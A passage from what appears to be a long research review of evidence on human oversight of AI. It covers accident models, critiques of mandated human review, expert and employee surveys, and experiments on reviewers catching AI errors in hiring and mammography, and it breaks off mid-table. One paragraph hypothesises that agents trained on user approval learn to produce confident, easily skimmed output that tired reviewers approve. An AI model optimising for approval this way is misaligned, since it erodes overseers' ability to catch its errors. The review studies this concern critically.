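Multiplying miss rates treats a safeguard as a filter that cases pass through once. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a different account of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a regulator, acts on a process and uses feedback about the results to update its model of the process. If the feedback is missing or wrong, the controller can make a dangerous decision that looks sensible, even if every component works as intended.

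*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which involved both broken equipment and poor feedback. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because workers had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full, and telling them to be more careful would not have given them a better gauge. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps.

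Many deployers get equally poor feedback. An employer learns how the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If a hiring assistant undervalues people with career gaps, a recruiter who sees one application at a time may never notice the pattern. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening at three levels. Reviewers correct single outputs, developers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. If a recruiter corrects a bad score without reporting it, that applicant benefits, but the assistant will keep making the same mistake.

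### The case against human review as a policy

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green finds two flaws in all three approaches. First, most research suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they accept bad advice and overrule good advice. Second, policymakers assume that human review works, so requiring it gives them false comfort about algorithms they ought to improve or reject.

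Green argues, partly on logical grounds, that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of arrest, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that changes no sentences serves no purpose, and that if the court doubted the program's accuracy, it should have kept the scores from judges until the program improved.

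Even if an algorithm predicts better than people on average, it can miss something obvious to a person, such as a note explaining that an applicant was in hospital. Human review could then improve on both the algorithm and the reviewer alone. Green doubts that people can reliably weigh such information against a score, which experiments can test. He proposes instead that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and wait for public review and approval before using it.

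Elish objects that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who reacted wrongly. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failure in the handover counts as the pilot's. An employer that writes "a recruiter approves every rejection" in its records puts the recruiter in a similar position.

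Elish chose her cases to explain the concept, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. After months of inquiry, blame fell on the manufacturer. Misplaced blame also doesn't prove that review fails to catch errors, but it does weaken the pressure on designers and managers, who could prevent further errors.

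Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing AI agents' work makes people worse at reviewing it. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission learn to click "approve" without reading, and they get less practice at the underlying work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may lose the feel for a strategic omission. Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, later agents will produce more of it.

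This is a position paper whose evidence comes largely from older forms of automation, studies of chatbots and users' own reports, so the loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out.

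### What reviewers would need

Defenders of human review mostly accept that adding a person achieves little by itself. Gaube and colleagues say reviewers need access to the relevant information and the ability to notice it and interpret it correctly. Reviewers also need the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and the intervention must be practical in the time available. Ines, the recruiter with 180 applications to read by the afternoon, had the training and authority but didn't have enough time.

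Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. They ask designers to make an agent's work easier to inspect, and deployers to give reviewers time, training, authority and access to people who know the field. They also acknowledge that an agent loses much of its value if users must review every action. If an agent takes 400 actions a day, spending even 30 seconds reviewing each one would take three hours and 20 minutes.

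Drawing on sociological research, Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that this attention to the individual reviewer overlooks how professionals build and maintain expertise through dealings with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. An AI application that sounds certain may discourage a doctor from consulting a colleague. If Banks is right, Ines could have a whole day and full authority and still review badly because she works alone. The essay offers a plausible mechanism, but it does not test whether consultation helps reviewers catch AI errors.

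The critics and defenders of human review partly agree. Green grants that it is an open empirical question how much better design could improve review, and he considers it promising to have people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend the same, along with breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. The two sides still disagree about whether employers will pay for good conditions, and whether review would then work well enough to justify a system that would be unacceptable without it. After any failure, defenders can say that some condition was missing, so researchers have to specify the conditions beforehand to test the defenders' claim fairly.

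### Predictions that data could test

If impact assessments work by influencing design, organisations that carry them out should change or cancel more projects than similar organisations that don't, and the changed applications should do less harm. If the product safety order holds, a firm that blocks uploads of client files should have fewer leaks than one that only forbids them.

Hospital records aren't enough to test whether layers are independent. The pharmacist sees only the errors that got past the doctor, so there is no record of how many of the others she would have missed. Researchers would have to plant errors and have each layer check all of them separately. If the share of errors that gets past every layer is well above the product of the individual miss rates, the layers share weaknesses.

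Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. This pattern is a useful warning sign, but reviewers may also have become quicker with practice. Planted errors are a better test. If reviewers catch fewer equally difficult errors after six months than in their first week, their attention or skill has probably declined. If they catch at least as many, the objection that people adapt becomes stronger.

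An experiment could also randomly assign some reviewers to have more time, better information and explicit authority to overrule. If Gaube and colleagues are right, these reviewers should catch clearly more errors without overruling more correct outputs. If Green's scepticism is justified, the gain should be small or cancelled out by extra mistaken overrides. To test Banks's theory, another group could have the same time and authority plus a colleague to consult. Elish's account could be tested with incident records instead. It predicts that when a design fault contributed to the harm, organisations will discipline the reviewer more often than they correct the design.

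## Surveys: what experts expect and what organisations report

Few organisations have tested their safeguards against a comparison group, so researchers have asked experts which measures they expect to work. Other surveys ask managers which measures their organisations use, and employees whether they follow the rules.

### What 76 experts expected of 27 measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey on 27 measures for designers of the largest general-purpose models. Of the 303 specialists invited, from fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination, 76 completed it. They said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological,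 radiological or nuclear harm. They could also answer that they didn't know or that the measure was not yet feasible.

Agreement varied by type of harm, so the table gives the lowest and highest figures for each of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
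| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| External audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| External assessment of the designer's own tests | 63–83% |
| Risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Risk limits that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |

When the experts chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, almost two-thirds included external audits.

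The exact order at the top means little, because with 76 respondents the gap between 91 and 87 per cent is about three people. A more serious limit is that the percentages show how many experts agreed but not how much harm they expected each measure to prevent. An expert who thinks incident reporting would prevent a tenth of disruptions and one who thinks it would prevent half could both choose "agree".

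Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that each measure was legally required, well implemented and overseen by a capable regulator. An expert could therefore rate risk assessments highly while expecting most companies to submit boilerplate. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may overestimate how well some measures work in practice. The experts' written comments are more cautious than their ratings, and several warned that companies have an interest in assessments that favour release. The choice of measures probably raised the ratings too, since the selection criteria included a plausible link to lower risk and earlier expert recommendations.

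People from industry, who would have to carry out the measures, mostly did not reply. They made up 17 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of the 52 respondents.

The results are only indirectly relevant to everyday applications. Risk assessments, filters and bans on high-stakes uses have close equivalents in a bank or hospital, but the list did not include staff training or human review of individual outputs.

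### Expert surveys from 2023 and 2025

An older survey found even broader agreement. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey in which 51 of 92 invited experts responded to 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement. For seven practices, including risk assessment before deployment, external audits and monitoring of how people use a system, the figure was 98 per cent.

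Respondents from the AI companies agreed more strongly than academics, with an average of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. The low turnout from industry in the later survey therefore may not have inflated its results. But Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, and people can support a practice as a sensible precaution without expecting much from it. The median respondent also took only 11 minutes to finish, or less than 15 seconds per rating.

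The experts were least sure about enterprise risk management, in which a company handles all its risks through one system. Thirteen of the 51 (26 per cent) answered "I don't know", though some may not have known the term. Still, NIST's framework and the ISO standard on AI management systems recommend something similar, so it is awkward that a quarter of these specialists had no opinion.

A more recent survey comes closer to estimating the size of an effect. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts estimated how severe 24 kinds of AI harm would be over five years, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did so once assuming that organisations and governments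 add no further AI safeguards, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With those efforts, the average severity estimate was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower, depending on the risk.

The effect is larger than it looks, because each step on the scale covers a wide range. A "substantial" financial loss is $1 million to $100 million, and a "severe" one is $100 million to $10 billion. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent.

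The difference cannot be attributed to any single safeguard, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the "efforts" undefined and each expert may have imagined different ones. The same people also rated both scenarios, and many would have found it odd to give the same score to the one with extra precautions. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

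### Policies, training and review at work

Research on what companies do relies heavily on accounts from their staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies and surveys in 28, but ran controlled experiments in only two. Since 2023, practitioners have more often described dedicated staff, routine fairness tests and standard documentation, though some worry that the documentation is becoming a compliance exercise.

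The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran one of the largest surveys of employees, covering more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. KPMG sells advice on AI governance. Lockey and Gillespie, who co-wrote the study, disclose in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that a partnership between the university and KPMG Australia funds Lockey's position.

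In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), two in five employees reported that their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know. In organisations that use AI, 52 per cent of employees in advanced economies and 71 per cent in emerging ones said that the organisation regularly monitors its systems. Employees seldom see this monitoring, so they can easily be wrong about it. Their answers about policies are more useful, because a policy can hardly change what staff do if they have never heard of it.

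*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, 54 to 59 per cent said that their teams' systems can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The survey also found that 87 per cent want a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey, apparently for Avanade, an IT consultancy that stands to gain from this last finding and whose chief executive comments on the results.

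In the same survey, 45 per cent of managers believed that their staff use AI output without checking it. In the Melbourne study, 66 per cent of employees said they had done this themselves. If the employees' figure is roughly right, this happens in almost every large company, and more than half of the managers are either unaware of it or unwilling to report it.

### How many employees admit breaking the rules

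Estimates of rule-breaking vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) covers a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte and mentions a Microsoft report that put unauthorised AI use at 71 per cent. The Week's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025) describes studies collected by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency. Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) reports research by PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT systems. The Australian part of that research covered only 250 people, according to Sean Mitchell's *Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds* (2026).

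| Survey | Respondents | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, in Claims Journal | 25,000 UK workers | Using an AI tool that the employer bans or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Studies cited by Jobs and Skills Australia, in The Week | Workers, especially white-collar | Using AI behind their manager's back | 21–27% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | Putting company information into a public AI tool | 48% |
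| PagerDuty, in Udinmwen | Office workers | Secretly using banned AI tools | About 66% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Deloitte's figure is a share of all workers, but only 63 per cent of them had used AI at work, so the share among users is about 15 per cent. The Melbourne figure includes people who said they did it "rarely", and without them it falls from 48 to 34 per cent. Hiding AI use from a manager isn't always against the rules, and uploading a press release is less serious than uploading a client's contract.

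Sponsors' commercial interests may also affect the figures. Companies that sell approved AI tools or ways of controlling AI benefit from alarming numbers. But Deloitte also sells advice on AI and published the lowest figure in the table, so commercial interest cannot fully explain the differences.

All these surveys depend on people reporting their own misconduct. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but KPMG warns that the results may still understate the problem because respondents want to look good. In the Australian studies, workers said they hide their AI use because it feels like cheating or they fear seeming lazy, and they might hide it from a pollster for the same reasons. Other respondents can't answer accurately because they don't know the rules. In the Melbourne study, 56 per cent had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

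A list experiment would reduce the first problem, because respondents report only how many habits they have, not which ones. Half of the respondents see a list of four harmless habits. The other half see the same four plus "putting client data into a public chatbot". If the first group averages 1.8 habits and the second 2.2, about 40 per cent of people put client data into a public chatbot.

### Why bans and training can look harmful

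Surprisingly, employees in the Melbourne study were most likely to report behaviour such as uploading company information when their employer had banned generative AI.

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Employees who reported such behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy that guides use | 56% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

KPMG concludes that bans may be ineffective. That is possible, and determined employees do get round them. Claims Journal reports that Gloucestershire Police dismissed an employee who had used personal accounts to get round blocked sites. But the same pattern could appear even if bans worked well.

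One reason is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is the cause. An employer may ban AI after discovering that staff have uploaded customer data. The survey asked how often employees had ever done such things at work, so their answers may include uploads from before the ban. Employers that handle sensitive data may also be more likely to write a policy, and their staff have more of this data to leak.

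KPMG describes these figures as shares of employees who use AI, so they may also exclude people who obey a ban. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. In the firm without a policy, 70 people use AI and 33 per cent of them, or 23 people, upload company information. In the other firm, a ban has reduced the number of users to 20, of whom 67 per cent, or 13 people, upload it. The ban has cut the number of people uploading by almost half, although the survey figure for that firm is twice as high.

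Part of the gap may also come from the definition, because this group of behaviours included using AI in ways that break policies or guidelines, and that is hard to do in a firm without any.

Employees with some AI education or training were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of the others). Trained people use AI more, which gives them more chances to misuse it, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for frequency of use. KPMG suggests that trained employees may trust AI too much, may have formed bad habits before their employer issued guidelines, or may feel entitled to decide for themselves. They may also be better at recognising their own lapses.

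Yet the trained employees were also more likely to say that they usually engage critically with AI (53 per cent, against 40 per cent of those without training). Both findings can be true because someone who checks AI output nearly every time but skipped it once last year counts in both groups. Lockey and Gillespie later wrote that AI literacy and training are associated with more critical engagement and fewer errors. All of these findings compare people who had training with people who did not, so they may partly reflect which employees seek it out, such as the ambitious or technically minded. The differences are also small. Training accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in complacent use, and about the same for critical engagement.

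### Claims that AI governance brings better results

Some companies report the opposite, with governance accompanying success. EY (2025), a consulting firm that sells AI governance services, surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries and announced that companies with more advanced responsible AI measures were "pulling ahead" of others. According to EY, executives whose companies monitor AI in real time were 34 per cent more likely to report improvements in revenue growth and 65 per cent more likely to report improved cost savings.

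Such relative figures are hard to judge without the starting point. An increase of 34 per cent could mean a rise from 10 to 13 per cent of companies or from 50 to 67 per cent. Reverse causation is also likely, since a growing company can afford real-time monitoring more easily than one that is laying off staff. The same executives also reported both the safeguards and the results, and an executive who persuaded the board to pay for a monitoring system has a motive to believe that it works.

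IBM's annual breach reports are a popular source for the claim that weak AI governance leads to security incidents. The Ponemon Institute conducts the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyses it. IBM (2025) found that 63 per cent of breached organisations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. The 2026 figure was 68 per cent, according to ComplexDiscovery.

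These figures can't show that a policy prevents breaches, because every organisation in the sample had suffered one (602 organisations over one year in the 2026 sample, according to TechCentral.ie). Callahan's *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* reports that 92 per cent of those with AI breaches lacked basic access controls. But if 92 per cent of all companies lack these controls, we would expect the same figure even if the controls made no difference. To learn whether they help, IBM would need to know how many similar companies without a breach have them.

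The share of organisations with incidents involving shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval, rose from 20 to 43 per cent between the two years, according to ComplexDiscovery. Over the same period, the share that required IT approval before deployment fell from 45 to 38 per cent, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Less control may have led to more incidents, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because employees also had more AI tools to choose from in 2026 and investigators may have become more likely to ask whether AI was involved.

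Better detection can make a successful safeguard look like a failure. Suppose a firm has 100 AI incidents a year and notices 20 per cent of them, so it reports 20. A similar firm with good governance has only 60 incidents but notices 70 per cent, so it reports 42. In a survey, the better-run firm would appear to have about twice as many incidents. EY claims that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees see "far fewer risks". Better detection is a less likely explanation here, since monitoring should turn up more problems, but the claim still depends on executives' judgement of their own programmes.

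*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared 480 AI incidents with nine provisions from the AI Act, NIST's framework and EU data protection law. Compliance with the AI Act's provisions was 17 times as high in incidents that the organisation had detected itself as in the rest. The researchers warn that selection bias may explain this. An organisation that looks for its own faults probably takes its other duties seriously too, so monitoring may be more a sign of a careful organisation than the reason for its compliance.

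## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Experimenters can measure how many AI errors reviewers catch because they know which advice is wrong and can count the corrections, whereas surveys can't count errors that reviewers didn't notice. Experiments have mostly tested the kind of human review that laws describe, in which one person receives a finished recommendation and accepts or rejects it.

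### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI adviser. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

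The researchers used these results to train AI advisers to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" adviser used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" adviser used the same information except gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals from the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair adviser and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told participants which adviser they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed a grade beside each characteristic, so participants could see when an applicant had gained marks for being a man.

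Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair adviser and, according to the conference paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic adviser. The detailed results in the longer official report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), are milder. There, the generic adviser weakened the overall preference for women, and the reversal appeared among male professionals.

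The generic adviser also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. This shift was larger among the Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. The fair adviser did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians. That adviser ignored both gender and nationality, so it isn't clear why only the gender bias changed.

The professionals mostly disregarded the advice, so these results do not show blind obedience. Even when the adviser rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the fair adviser no more often than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a program's advice even when it is good. Bankers with the generic adviser got back an average of 110 points per loan, but would have earned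 120 by always following its advice. This gap may be overstated, because the researchers did not set aside separate applicants to test the adviser on.

Even advice that people mostly ignore can skew the overall result. Suppose an AI adviser prefers the man in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and reviewers follow it 55 per cent of the time. They will choose 550 men and 450 women, whereas the AI alone would have chosen 1,000 men. Human review would then remove most of the discrimination, but only because the advice has little effect on reviewers' choices, and they would ignore good advice just as often.

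*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight "may even perpetuate" discrimination. That is fair if the alternative is professionals deciding without AI. But the experiment doesn't show that human review is worse than full automation, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

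The professionals rated the two advisers as equally fair and equally accurate, although the researchers had told them how the two differed. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it. An employer that asks its reviewers how they use a system may therefore learn little about what they do. In later interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The stakes in the experiment were only a few euros, so professionals considering a real vacancy or loan might take more care.

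### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a task in which individual mistakes are easier to identify than in the hiring experiment. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They chose a suggested rating for each image and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

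Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results by level of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

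Suppose a hospital's AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. At these rates, an inexperienced reviewer would correct about 10 of the errors (50 × 0.198), with 40 left uncorrected, and a very experienced one would correct about 23 (50 × 0.455), with 27 left uncorrected.

Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones. In the experiment, very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating 17.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. Among the hospital's 950 correct cases, that would be about 168 new errors, against 23 corrections. Human review reduces the number of errors only if

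e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer corrects 45.5 per cent of the errors, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 2.4 per cent of the correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, as in the last 40 images of the experiment, the limit rises to 19.5 per cent, and the very experienced radiologists would just have met it. The same reviewer can therefore improve a poor system and make a good one worse.

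A rating one step away from the correct one counts as an error even though it may lead to the same treatment, so the figure of 168 is not a count of harmed patients.

The experiment's high error rate also makes it risky to apply these percentages to a real hospital. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion in three of every ten images may become suspicious. A reviewer who goes days without seeing an error may be less alert and catch fewer than 10 or 23 of the 50. But no patient depended on the readings, and radiologists may look harder when one does. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those of a working system. Sánchez accepts the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it does so in practice.

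The radiologists also always saw a suggestion, so these figures don't show how they would have done without one. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent when they had the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of this drop is also uncertain.

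*From model failure to system harm* summarises a larger randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. In another experiment that Sánchez covers, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

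Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they covered, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. To compare tests with different scoring, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of person and AI together − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

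People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and about 2 points lower than the better of people and AI.

If the AI would otherwise decide by itself, the value of human review depends on how well the person and the AI perform together compared with the AI alone. Together they did clearly worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46).

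Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and AI accuracy for different tasks. The figures below are their percentages converted to errors per 1,000 cases.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 270 | 450 | 310 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 270 | 190 | 100 |

Pairing a person with the AI caused 40 extra errors in the hotel review task and prevented 170 in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This fits Green's objection to asking staff to correct algorithms that predict better than they do. Human review seems to work worst when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer, which is also when an organisation has the best reason to automate.

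About 98 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one application. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall disadvantage disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Accuracy scores also usually count all errors equally, so a pharmacist who introduces ten harmless delays and stops one fatal dose would lower the score, even though the hospital is clearly better off with her review.

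The same researchers published a successor in October 2026 that covered only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. The agents found 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

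Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, or 9 per cent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The others can show whether the AI helps a reviewer, but not whether the two together do better than the AI alone. One trial that included this test, described by Sánchez, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Today's models are far more capable, so there are probably now more tasks on which the AI is stronger than the reviewer, and on such tasks adding a reviewer has tended to make results worse.

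Defenders of human review can object that most experiments give reviewers little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

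When participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, humans and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero). When participants got explanations but no feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Feedback is easier to provide in cancer screening than in hiring, where employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

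### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from a breast screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, 53,043 to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the usual double reading.

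The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with 10 marking the images most likely to show cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent went to a single reader. The AI helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas but never cleared a woman by itself.

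*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) is the trial's final analysis. Sánchez brings together its results and the earlier detection figures.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
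| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found about 29 per cent more cancers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

If single reading had let more dangerous tumours through, many of them would have been found between screenings, as what doctors call interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but this amounts to roughly 82 cancers with AI against 93 without. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent, so the difference is not statistically significant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result when it says that the AI "reduces the rate" by 12 per cent. The trial did establish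 that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure.

The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer, so some of the extra detections may not have helped the women.

Results elsewhere are consistent with this. In a Korean study covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists working alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. In a separate Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The review advises against averaging the results of these studies because they addressed different questions.

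### Which conditions separate success from failure

The Swedish trial looks better than the discouraging averages partly because of what it compared. It tested radiologists using AI against radiologists working without it, a comparison in which people with AI usually do well. It had no group in which the AI decided alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The Swedish result is therefore good evidence for adding AI to human work, but much weaker evidence that people catch the AI's mistakes.

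The designs also differed in what the AI gave people and what they did with it.

| Study | What the AI provided | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
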